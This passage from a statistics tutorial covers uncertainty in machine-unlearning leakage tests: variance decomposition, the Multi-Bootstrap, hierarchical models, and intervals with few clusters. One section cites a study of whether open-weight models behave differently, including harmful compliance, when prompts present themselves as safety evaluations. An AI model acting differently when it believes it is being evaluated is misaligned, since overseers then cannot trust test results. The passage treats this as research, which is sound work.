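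Prompts can also be crossed with secrets. Many testers write a few templates, such as "Complete this sentence about [name]", and use each one with every name. If a template is unusually good at drawing out knowledge, it will raise the leakage rate for every secret. A tester who uses ten templates therefore has only ten to generalize from, even if filling in the names produces 200 different prompts.

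### The variance of the average

Each verdict of the leak detector can be written as a sum:

$$h_{msp} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms} + e_{msp}$$

Here μ is the true leakage rate, a is how far model m lies above or below it, and b is the same for secret s. The interaction c covers the possibility that one model has kept a particular secret that the others have lost. The remainder e covers differences between prompts and the chance in the sampled answers. If the four random parts are uncorrelated and each has its own variance, the average over M models, S secrets and P prompts per secret has variance

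$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{MS} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{MSP}$$

Only the last term includes the number of prompts. Suppose the four variances in the invented study are as follows. They add up to 0.0475, the variance of a yes-or-no result with a 5% leakage rate (0.05 × 0.95).

| Source | Variance | Number of units | Contribution to the variance of the average |
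|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | 0.012 | 20 | 0.000600 |
| Models | 0.001 | 4 | 0.000250 |
| Interaction | 0.004 | 80 | 0.000050 |
| Remainder | 0.0305 | 800 | 0.000038 |
| Total | 0.0475 | | 0.000938 |

The square root of 0.000938 gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If all 800 answers were independent, it would be 0.8 points. The design effect is almost 16, so the study has as much information as about 51 independent answers. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 3.5% to 6.5% under independence, and from −1% to 11% with the correct standard error. A leakage rate can't be negative, so a symmetric interval is a poor fit for a rate this low, but the upper end gives a fair idea of how uncertain the estimate is.

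The remainder is by far the largest of the four variances, but it affects the average least because it is averaged over 800 separate draws. The variance between models is the smallest, yet it accounts for over a quarter of the average's total variance because there are only four models.

The formula also shows what the team would gain from a larger study:

| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
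| 4 models, 20 secrets, 10 prompts per secret | 800 | 3.1 points |
| Ten times as many prompts | 8,000 | 3.0 points |
| Twice as many models | 1,600 | 2.8 points |
| Twice as many secrets | 1,600 | 2.4 points |
| A different set of 20 secrets for each model | 800 | 2.2 points |

Even an unlimited number of prompts would leave the standard error at 3.0. Among the simple extensions, doubling the secrets helps most, but it may change the task, since removing 40 facts from a model can be harder than removing 20. The last design avoids this problem by giving each model its own 20 secrets to unlearn, for 80 in total. Secrets are then nested within models, so the team can no longer compare models on the same secrets. The standard error is smaller, but the main drawback is that it is harder to estimate, because the answers form only four independent groups.

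Which of the four terms to include in the standard error depends on the claim. If the team wants to describe only these four models and these 20 secrets, it can treat just the prompts and answers as sampled, and the standard error is 0.6 points. The standard error is 2.6 points for a claim about these four models and secrets of this kind, and 1.8 points for a claim about the unlearning method applied to these 20 secrets. A claim about the method and secrets of this kind requires all four terms, which give 3.1 points. Treating all answers as independent gives 0.8 points, which is not the correct standard error for any of these claims.

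This example simplifies by treating the remainder as independent for every answer. In fact, all four models received the same 200 prompts, and a prompt that draws out a secret from one model may well do so from another. Suppose 0.005 of the remainder comes from these shared differences between prompts. If the 200 prompts are written separately, the study averages this part over 200 draws, and the standard error is still 3.1 points. If the study instead uses ten templates for all 20 secrets, it averages over only ten draws, and the standard error rises to 3.8 points.

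Real studies also often have more answers for some secrets or models than for others. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives a version of the formula for such uneven data. It multiplies each variance by ν, the average number of answers that share a unit with a given answer (counting that answer itself), and divides by the total number of answers N. In the invented study, ν is 40 for secrets and 200 for models. If one secret had 105 prompts and the other 19 had 5 each, there would still be 800 answers, but more than half would be about one secret. ν for secrets would then be 230, and the standard error of the plain average would be 6.3 points. In Owen's example of 100 million Netflix film ratings, ν is about 56,200 for films, so a calculation that ignores the clustering would understate the part of the variance that comes from films by that factor.

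### The Multi-Bootstrap

In practice, nobody knows the four variances. A tester could estimate each of them and insert them in the formula, or use a bootstrap that redraws models and secrets together. Sellam and colleagues call their version the Multi-Bootstrap. For a leakage test it works like this:

1. Draw M models at random, with replacement, from the M models in the study.
2. Separately draw S secrets, with replacement, from the S secrets. The same drawn secrets apply to all the drawn models.
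3. For every pair of a drawn model and a drawn secret, keep all the answers to all the prompts.
4. Compute the leakage rate over these answers.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

If step 1 draws a model twice and step 2 draws a secret three times, each of the ten answers from that pair counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) uses the same rule for experiments in which people respond to words. If a person responded to one word several times, each of those responses appears in the resample the same number of times.

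Since all the prompts in a cell stay together, the tester can first replace each cell with its average. This turns the 800 answers into a table of 80 leakage rates, and the bootstrap resamples its rows and columns. The minimal code published by Sellam and colleagues takes a similar table, with one column per training seed and one row per test example.

Redrawing the prompts within each chosen secret as well makes the standard error too large, because differences between prompts already affect the averages for the secrets and are therefore included when the secrets are redrawn. *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000) compared six ways to resample nested data and found that redrawing whole clusters gave the best variance for an average. Redrawing within clusters as well counted the within-cluster variation about twice. When all secrets share the same ten templates, however, the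 templates are a third crossed factor, and the tester has to redraw them separately.

Sellam and colleagues also prove a theorem about the method. Let L be the true rate, L̂ the measured rate, and L* the rate in a redraw. If the numbers of models and secrets both grow without limit and stay in a fixed proportion, then

$$\sqrt{M+S}\,(\hat{L} - L) \to N(0, \sigma^2) \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{M+S}\,(L^* - \hat{L}) \to N(0, \sigma^2)$$

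where the second limit holds for the data actually observed. In other words, in a large enough study the redrawn rates scatter around the measured rate just as the measured rate scatters around the truth.

The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws from one procedure and that the test examples are independent draws from one population. In a leakage test, the secrets must serve as the examples, since prompts about the same secret are not independent. The measure must be an average over examples, and its squared values must have finite averages, which is always true of yes-or-no verdicts. The theorem also states that σ² is above zero, but this does not follow from the other conditions, so it is effectively another assumption. It requires that either the models or the secrets differ in their true average leakage.

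The proof gives no useful rate of convergence, so it cannot show whether four models are enough. That question needs simulations.

The case study in the same paper is now mainly of historical interest. It concerns BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, although training each of the 25 copies took about four and a half days on 16 specialized chips. Researchers had tried to reduce gender bias in BERT by adding training sentences with pronouns such as "he" and "she" swapped. Sellam and colleagues asked whether training on the altered text from the start worked better than adding it at the end. They tested the models with sentences about 60 occupations and measured bias as the correlation between a model's gender associations for each occupation and US employment statistics. The average correlation was 0.256 in the 25 models that got the altered text at the end and 0.192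 in 25 others trained on it from the start.

The p-value was the share of 1,000 redraws in which the difference pointed the other way:

| What the bootstrap redrew | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who redrew only the seeds would have reported a clear benefit, which would have been a legitimate finding about these 60 occupations. The evidence that the benefit extends to occupations in general was weak, since 132 of the 1,000 redraws favored the other method. A leakage test that redraws only the models, or only the secrets, carries the same risk of overconfidence.

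The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case study, because a correlation is not an average over occupations. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for measures that behave like averages in large samples, and a correlation normally does.

### Why no bootstrap is exact

Similar methods predate the Multi-Bootstrap. In 1987, Brennan, Harris and Hanson resampled both people and test questions to study educational tests. Owen later named this method the pigeonhole bootstrap, after a statistical model from 1956. McCullagh had already shown that no bootstrap of this type can estimate the variance correctly for all crossed tables.

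For a complete table, there is a standard unbiased estimate of the variance of the average:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{v_M}{M} + \frac{v_S}{S} - \frac{v_R}{MS}$$

Here v_M is the variance among the model averages, v_S is the variance among the secret averages, and v_R is the variance left in the cells after removing the differences between models and between secrets. The last term has a minus sign because chance variation in the cells makes both the model averages and the secret averages differ a little. The first two terms therefore include this variation twice, and the subtraction removes the duplicate.

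The subtraction can make the estimate negative. The 40 leaks in the invented study could have been spread evenly, with two for each secret, ten for each model and no more than one in any cell. The model averages would then all be the same, and so would the secret averages, so the first two terms would be zero and the estimate would be about −0.00004. The true variance can't be negative, but an unbiased estimate has to be too low in some studies to make up for those in which it is too high.

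McCullagh proves that, within a broad class of variance formulas, any formula that approaches the true variance in large tables for every combination of sources of variation must sometimes give negative values. This class includes the variance from any resampling scheme that draws in the same way regardless of the data. But a bootstrap variance is never negative, because it is the variance of a set of redrawn rates. So no such scheme can approach the true variance in large tables whatever the sources of variation.

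Redrawing rows and columns adds the last term instead of subtracting it, so it counts the variation in the cells about three times instead of once. If only the cells varied, with no average differences between models or between secrets, the bootstrap variance in a big table would be nearly three times the correct value, and the standard error about 1.7 times. In most real tables, differences between models or between secrets contribute much more to the variance than the cells do, so the error is small. Statisticians therefore describe the method as mildly conservative.

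With few models, a second error works in the opposite direction. The bootstrap multiplies the contribution of models by (M − 1)/M and that of secrets by (S − 1)/S. For four models and 20 secrets, these factors are 0.75 and 0.95, while the contribution of the cells is multiplied by 2.4. In the invented study, the errors nearly cancel. The average bootstrap variance is 3% too high, and the bootstrap and true standard errors both round to 3.1 points. But if the variance between models were ten times larger, the bootstrap would give a standard error of about 5.2 points instead of the true 5.6. Unlearning studies often have very few models, so the bootstrap may underestimate their uncertainty.

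For large, sparse tables, Owen suggests a possible correction, which is to run a second bootstrap that redraws the cells independently and subtract twice its variance from the original variance. This would be a mistake for the small, complete table in the invented study. It would reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.2, because it would also remove much of the real variation between secrets. Owen notes that the corrected variance can even be negative, and that it may be better to accept an interval that is slightly too wide.

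The overestimate grows with the number of crossed factors. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, show that a bootstrap over any number of crossed factors counts variation specific to a combination of k factors about 2ᵏ − 1 times. If a tester redraws models, secrets and templates, the bootstrap counts the interaction between any two of them about three times and variation specific to a combination of all three about seven times. The theory requires that no single unit contributes a large share of the data. With four models, each contributes a quarter, which makes Owen and Eckles's bound on the approximation error too loose to be useful.

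A formula can replace the redrawing. The tester computes one clustered variance with the secrets as clusters and another with the models as clusters, adds them, and subtracts a third with the 80 model-secret pairs as clusters. The subtraction is needed because the sum double-counts answers that share both a model and a secret. With the invented variances, the calculation is 0.000688 + 0.000338 − 0.000088 = 0.000938, which is the correct total. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) proves that this estimate approaches the true variance in large samples under its stated conditions. Like the unbiased estimate, this one can be negative in a small study.

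McCullagh's proof does not rule out bootstraps that adapt to the data. Hounyo and Lin (2026), in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*, developed one for regression, which includes the plain average as a special case. Their procedure first classifies the data into one of five situations, depending on how the clusters contribute to the variation, and then chooses how to resample. In two of these situations, the estimate does not follow a bell curve even in large samples. The procedure is valid in four of the five, and simulations confirmed its accuracy.

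### Hierarchical models

Instead of redrawing the data, a tester can fit a statistical model of how the leaks arise. Such models go by the names hierarchical, multilevel or mixed-effects. A typical one for leakage describes the log-odds that a model reveals a secret:

$$\log\frac{p_{ms}}{1 - p_{ms}} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}$$

Here p is the probability of a leak for model m and secret s, and a, b and c again stand for differences between models, between secrets and between their combinations. Each follows a bell curve around zero, and software estimates each curve's width. Modelling the log-odds, which can take any value, keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. This matters at low leakage rates. In the invented study, the average rate is 5% and the standard deviation between secrets is 11 percentage points, so a bell curve for the rates themselves would include many negative ones. Lin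 provides a short R script for a model with crossed effects, with independent sessions in place of separately trained models and test items in place of secrets.

The value μ describes a typical secret and a typical model, and the average leakage rate can be much higher. Suppose the log-odds of leakage have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2 across secrets, and do not vary between models. The typical secret then leaks 0.7% of the time, but the average over all secrets is about 3.2%, because a few leak very often. To report a leakage rate, the tester has to average the probabilities over the whole distribution of secrets and models.

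A hierarchical model can do three things that the bootstrap cannot. It estimates how much of the variation comes from secrets and how much from language models, which helps in planning the next study. It also gives a more sensible estimate for each secret. If a secret never leaked in 40 answers, the hierarchical model will estimate its leakage rate as somewhat above zero, because the results for the other secrets show what rates are plausible. Finally, it can handle different numbers of prompts per secret without giving most of the weight to the secret tested most.

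In return, the tester has to accept more assumptions. The secrets must be exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance marks some of them as more likely to leak. If famous people's secrets leak more, the tester must add a term for fame to the model. The differences between secrets must also follow the assumed curve. Unlearning could easily produce two groups instead, with most secrets gone and a few fully intact, and a single bell curve fits such data badly. Owen raises similar doubts about using these models on large commercial datasets, where the data may be far from normal, some units may vary more than others, and the amount of variation may depend on how much data each unit has. Owen adds that severely uneven data make the models hard to fit. The pigeonhole bootstrap does not assume bell curves and tolerates unequal variances.

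In a balanced study, averaging within clusters first and fitting a multilevel model often give similar overall rates. Lin notes that the two are mathematically equivalent when all clusters have the same size, and so recommends averaging when the cluster-level summary is the target. This equivalence holds for models of the scores themselves, but a log-odds model can give a somewhat different answer.

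Neither approach makes up for having too few models. Lin suggests 20 or more for stable variance estimates but warns that no single cutoff is reliable. Lin also treats the cluster bootstrap as a check on other results, not as the default remedy when clusters are few. With very few models, the recommendation is to describe the ones tested and not to generalize to others.

A Bayesian hierarchical model will still produce an interval for the method from four models. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution chosen in advance to describe how much models are likely to differ. Four models provide so little information about this variation that the prior largely determines the upper end of the interval. The prior could reasonably come from earlier studies that repeated similar unlearning runs many times. Without such studies, a tester can report the interval under several priors. If it changes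 a great deal, the data from four models are not enough to settle the question.

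## Tests of whether the intervals are right when units are few

Researchers can use simulation to check whether three or four models are enough for accurate Multi-Bootstrap intervals, which the theorem behind the method cannot establish. They choose a true rate, generate many datasets from it, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain the true rate. They can also treat a large collection of real results as the truth and draw small samples from it.

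### Simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval when samples are large. They drew 100 true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers for each rate and test size. This made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the process five times.

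On each set they compared the textbook interval, a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. After s successes in n answers, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and the interval is its middle 95%.

The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the 95% textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as their stated confidence level at every sample size, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

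The Bayesian interval had an advantage because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees that its average coverage is 95%. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the textbook one, and often better in small tests.

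Coverage averaged over all rates from 0 to 1 is a poor guide to coverage at the low rates that matter after unlearning. If a model leaks 5% of secrets of some kind and a tester checks 20 of them with one answer each, no secret leaks in 36% of such tests. The textbook and bootstrap intervals then shrink to the point zero and miss the true rate, so their coverage can't exceed 64%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals cover the true rate in 92% of such tests, and Clopper-Pearson in 98%.

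Both failures have the same cause. The textbook standard error uses the observed rate as if it were the true one, and the bootstrap uses the observed answers as if they were the whole population, so both intervals exclude rates above zero when the test found no leaks. The other three intervals include rates above zero that could also have produced that result.

Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results too, from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some other textbook intervals extended below 0% or above 100%. With 20 questions, the lower end falls below 0% whenever the measured rate is above zero but below 16%.

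Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and also found that the textbook and ordinary bootstrap intervals were the least accurate. Anglin improves the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before redrawing. After 20 clean answers, each redraw then picks 22 answers from a set that includes one invented leak, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 14%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals in tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

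Accurate intervals are harder to get when questions are clustered. In their second simulation, Bowyer and colleagues grouped the questions as in a reading test with several questions about each passage. Each passage had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, and a random number d controlled how much the passages differed. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), which averages about 0.6, so answers about the same passage were strongly related.

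In small tests, intervals that ignored the passages and intervals from the clustered standard error both had the wrong coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the passages had the right coverage at every test size. But the simulation again generated the data from that model and its priors, and the comparison left out the usual small-sample corrections for clustered errors. The simulation shows that the uncorrected clustered interval fails with few clusters, but not that a Bayesian model is the only remedy.

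### One hundred problems from fewer and fewer templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested intervals on real answers to GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark in which each template produces many variants of one problem. The data involve no unlearning, but the templates correspond to the secrets in a leakage test and the variants correspond to the prompts.

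A small mathematics model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times each. Qiu treated the score over this whole pool as the truth and drew tests of 100 problems from it, using 16 answers per problem. The mix of difficulty stayed the same, but the problems came from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. Qiu drew 1,000 tests of each kind:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, all problems treated as independent | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
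|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that treated all problems as independent stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the actual spread more than tripled. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so with ten variants of each of ten templates, the design effect is 7.7 and the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

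Redrawing whole templates restored most of the lost coverage, but with ten templates it was still only 85%. The ten templates were split across three difficulty levels, with three or four in each. A bootstrap that redraws within groups this small underestimates the variance between templates by a quarter to a third.

The 99% in the first row has a different cause. Each test with 100 templates used a large share of the pool, including 30 of the 50 templates at one difficulty level, so any two tests overlapped heavily and their scores differed less than the formula for independent draws predicts. Survey statisticians allow for this with a finite-population correction, which multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T when a test uses t of T sources. If a team planted 40 secrets and tested 30 of them, the variance from the choice of secrets would be a quarter of its usual size for a claim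 about those 40. If the team tested all 40, that variance would be zero, as it is when the secrets are treated as fixed.

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems and drew tests of 40 tasks. Grouping by project mattered much less than grouping by template had, with a typical intraclass correlation of 0.034. The standard deviation of the score rose from 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random to 9.0 points when 20 tasks came from each of two projects.

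A bootstrap over projects did poorly when there were few of them. Its intervals covered the truth 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one project, every redraw contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. The interval that ignored projects still covered the truth 83% of the time in that case. Redrawing clusters can thus be worse than ignoring them when there are only one or two.

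### Borrowing the missing variance from a pilot

A test with ten templates contains little information about how much templates differ, so Qiu estimated this from other data. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from a pilot that used templates from 15 other questions, with 4 variants of each template and 16 answers to each variant. Qiu then multiplied the ordinary standard error by the square root of the resulting design effect.

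With ten templates and ten variants, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gave 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 that Qiu had measured. On data outside the pilot, this correction raised coverage with ten templates from 54% to 93%. The SWE-bench pilot needed no new runs because Qiu used the published results of ten other systems. Coverage on SWE-bench was 94% to 95%, even with one project.

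The same pilot can help to plan a study. For t secrets out of a pool of T, with V prompts out of N possible ones for each, the formula that Qiu uses becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat{L}) = \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t} + \left(1 - \frac{V}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{tV}$$

The three variances describe differences between secrets, differences between prompts about one secret, and chance in the sampled answers. For the four layouts of GSM-Symbolic, the standard deviations predicted from the pilots were 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points, and those from new draws were 2.6, 3.9, 6.5 and 9.1. A team that wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points could therefore use 50 templates with two variants each. If it had only 20 templates, going from five to ten variants each would reduce the standard deviation by only 2%.

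These are medians over 20 random choices of pilot. A single pilot with 15 questions missed the actual increase in spread by up to about 16%, and one with six questions could underestimate it by 38%. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. Medical researchers have the same problem with pilot studies of whole clinics or villages, which average only eight clusters. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* warns that pilots of this size usually cannot estimate the main proportions with reasonable precision. Qiu's pilot also needed 2,560 answers, compared with 1,600 for one complete test, so this approach is worthwhile only if the team reuses the pilot for many tests or can take the numbers from earlier results.

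The correction did not work for scores over repeated attempts. Pass@16, the counterpart of leak@16, is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. The corrected intervals for pass@16 covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A pilot with 24 questions raised these figures to 88% and 82%. The low coverage may be partly because four variants per template are too few to estimate how such a score varies.

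The pilot and test data must also cover different secrets. Qiu first split the templates by difficulty level and later noticed that about 30 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions were also in the test data in an easier or harder version. The overlap did not affect scores based on single answers, but it made the correction for pass@16 look better than it was. A tester who has paraphrased or translated a fact should keep all its versions together, in either the pilot or the test data.

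Good coverage does not prove that the clusters are right. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems without templates, and Qiu grouped them by subject and difficulty. When each test took all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the scores varied only because the mix of subjects and difficulty varied. With a fixed mix, intervals that treated the problems as independent covered the true value 99% of the time. If a leakage test includes both addresses and book passages, the tester should fix their proportions and then measure how much secrets differ within each type.

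The largest assumption is that the earlier clusters vary as much as the present ones. Even among systems tested on the same SWE-bench tasks, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. An unlearning method that erases most secrets but leaves a few fully intact could have a far higher correlation than the method in the pilot, and an interval calculated from the pilot's correlation would then be too narrow.

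### A rare outcome in 20 clusters

Twenty clusters can be too few if most of them contain no events. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked whether models behave differently when a prompt presents a request as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 requests in two wordings each, put each wording into three settings (evaluation, live use and neutral), and collected seven answers to each version, for a total of 840 answers per model.

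One analysis compared OLMo-3 before and after instruction training to test whether the training changed the effect of the evaluation setting on harmful compliance. Harmful compliance is how often the model gave the harmful help requested. The p-value was 0.025 with clustered standard errors and 0.18 with a bootstrap that resampled whole requests.

The trained model gave harmful answers in only 48 of 840 cases, and 29 of those were to a single request. Twelve of the 20 requests produced no harmful answers. A redraw of 20 requests omits any given request 36% of the time, so many redraws left out the request with 29 harmful answers and lost more than half the total. The bootstrap that Burnat and Davidson used divides the change in each redrawn estimate by that redraw's own standard error. When few harmful answers remain, both the standard error and the ratio become erratic. The regression could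 not be fitted in 26 of 1,000 redraws.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the p-value of 0.18 to these unstable standard errors and keep 0.025 as their main result. They note that the estimate had the same sign in 99.5% of the redraws, which taken alone would suggest a p-value near 0.01. But 0.025 is also hard to trust, because it comes from a large-sample approximation applied to 20 clusters, one of which supplies most of the events. There is too little data to tell whether the effect is clear or doubtful. For refusals, which were common, the two methods nearly agreed, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062. Leaks after successful unlearning will usually be rare, like the harmful answers.

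### What two, three or four models can show

Some limits follow from the number of clusters alone:

| Independent units | 95% upper bound if none leaks | Distinct redraws | t multiplier for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | none |
| 2 | 78% | 3 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 63% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 53% | 35 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 126 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 26% | 92,378 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 14% | about 69 billion | 2.1 |

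The second column applies the zero-leak formula to whole secrets or models. If one model gives 200 clean answers, ten about each of 20 secrets, up to 14% of secrets of this kind could still leak in the same test. The bound would be 1.5% if all 200 answers were independent. If four models are all clean, up to 53% of the models that the procedure produces could still leak. The same bounds apply to the average leakage rate, because a unit that gives several answers is at least as likely to show a leak as one that gives a single answer.

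A bootstrap over four models can draw only 35 different samples, and the average of each sample lies within the range of the four observed leak rates. If a new model is equally likely to leak more or less than the true average, all four rates fall on the same side of that average one time in eight. The bootstrap interval then misses the true average, so its coverage is at most 87.5%. The maximum is 75% for three models and 50% for two, similar to the 53% that Qiu measured with two software projects.

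The t multiplier replaces 1.96 when the data must also supply the estimate of the spread. Suppose that in the invented study with 800 answers the four models leaked 4, 8, 10 and 18 times in 200 answers each, which is 2%, 4%, 5% and 9%. The average is 5%, and the standard error calculated from these four rates is 1.5 points. For a claim about other models and the same 20 secrets, the three methods give:

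| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap over models | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 2.1% to 7.9% |
| t multiplier of 3.2 | 0.3% to 9.7% |

If the team had trained only the first and last of these models, the t interval would have run from −39% to 50%. A t interval can't be computed from one model, because a single rate contains no information about how much models differ.

### What each remedy assumes

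The t interval is the simplest remedy. It is exact if the models' averages follow a bell curve, but leakage rates near zero may not. Suppose one training run in ten leaves the secrets almost intact. A sample of four runs will include no such failure 66% of the time, and the t interval will then reflect only the small differences among the successful runs. When no model leaks, the standard error is zero, so the t interval's larger multiplier can't widen it.

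Each cluster pulls the average toward itself, which makes the clusters look more alike than they are. The bias-reduced clustered standard error, known as CR2, corrects for this. Analysts usually combine it with a t multiplier whose degrees of freedom depend on the data. The result matches the t interval for a plain average over clusters of equal size, but differs when clusters vary in size or when the analysis is a regression. For the three secrets in the first section, CR2 raises the clustered standard error from 12.5 points to 15.3, and with the multiplier of 4.3 the interval extends 66 points on either side of 20%.

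The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster and multiplies its deviation by a random weight, usually +1 or −1, as *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) describes for an average. To test whether the true rate could be 10%, the analyst takes each model's deviation from 10%, flips the signs at random many times, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. With four models, there are only 16 possible patterns of signs. The original pattern and its mirror image always count as extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 12.5%, and a 95% interval made this way can't exclude any value. A p-value below 5% requires at least six clusters.

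Sign flips also assume that deviations above and below the average are equally likely, which is false if most secrets are gone and a few leak constantly. For regressions with few clusters, *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports that the method appears to require the clusters to be similar in rather restrictive ways.

A Bayesian prior and a borrowed variance both use information from outside the study. If four models are all clean, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 45% for the share of models that leak. A prior worth another 20 clean models lowers the bound to 11%, but the lower bound is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to believe the earlier models resemble the new ones.

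| Remedy | Main assumption | With four models |
|---|---|---|
| t multiplier | Model averages follow a bell curve | Interval 1.6 times as wide as with 1.96 |
| CR2 | Independent clusters, and a bell curve for the t multiplier | Same as the t interval if clusters are equal in size |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Symmetric deviations and similar clusters | Can't exclude any rate at 95% confidence |
| Prior | Earlier beliefs about the models are right | Bound depends mostly on the prior |
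| Borrowed variance | Earlier models varied as much as these | Width depends mostly on the earlier study |

The number of clusters needed to make such corrections unnecessary depends on the method. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, which concerns medical trials, gives 30 to 40 for hierarchical models and 40 to 50 for generalized estimating equations, a related kind of regression. Few unlearning studies could train that many models. According to *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, reducing each cluster to a single summary and analyzing the summaries is particularly suitable when there are very few clusters. The t interval for the four models uses this approach.

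Lin recommends CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap as further checks when there are fewer than about 20 clusters. The advice to treat results as purely descriptive applies below about five models, where Lin regards every clustered method as highly unreliable. The team in the invented study has only four models, so it would report that they leaked on 2%, 4%, 5% and 9% of prompts. It could add an interval for each model that accounts for the choice of prompts, but it would make no claim about other models.

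Hou and Tang (2026) made this kind of choice in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, a study of logic puzzles. Their 24 puzzles with two solutions were relabeled versions of only three types. They judged three types too few to bootstrap, so they resampled individual puzzles instead. They stated that the resulting intervals apply only to versions of those three types.

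## Experiments that repeat training and unlearning

The team in the hypothetical study had only four models, too few to support a claim about other models. A few research groups have trained many more, mostly small image classifiers, to measure how much an unlearning result depends on which trained model the unlearning starts from.

### 75 trained models, ten unlearning runs each

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, 75 times from scratch, each time with a new training seed. They ran each unlearning method on every trained model with ten unlearning seeds, producing 750 unlearned models per method and forgotten class. In the full-class tasks, the model had to forget one of its 20 or 100 classes. In the sub-class task, the model sorted pictures into 20 broad classes and had to forget one narrower class within one of them. The main score, forget accuracy, was the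 share of test pictures from the forgotten class that the model still labeled correctly. It corresponds to a leakage rate.

They tested five methods. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retained data, and LFSSD is a variant that rescales this comparison within each layer. UNSIR trains on noise designed to damage the forgotten class and then repairs the rest. Bad Teacher makes the model imitate an untrained network on the forget set, and Random Labels trains on the forgotten pictures with random labels. The table splits the variance of forget accuracy, in squared percentage points, into a part from the trained model and a part from the unlearning run:

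| Method | Full class: trained model | Full class: unlearning run | Sub-class: trained model | Sub-class: unlearning run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected code | 455.2 | 0 | 295.1 | 0 |
| SSD, original code | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 0 | 0 | 43.6 | 0 |
| LFSSD, original code | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
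| Random Labels | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

The corrected SSD is deterministic, so repeating only the unlearning would give a standard deviation of zero. But across trained models, the standard deviation was about 21 percentage points in the full-class tasks.

The original SSD code averaged over batches of pictures before squaring, when it should have squared first, so its result depended on how the pictures were shuffled. Lanyon and colleagues fixed this but kept the old settings. The corrected SSD had very large variance, but nobody had tuned the settings for the corrected code, and better settings might reduce the variance.

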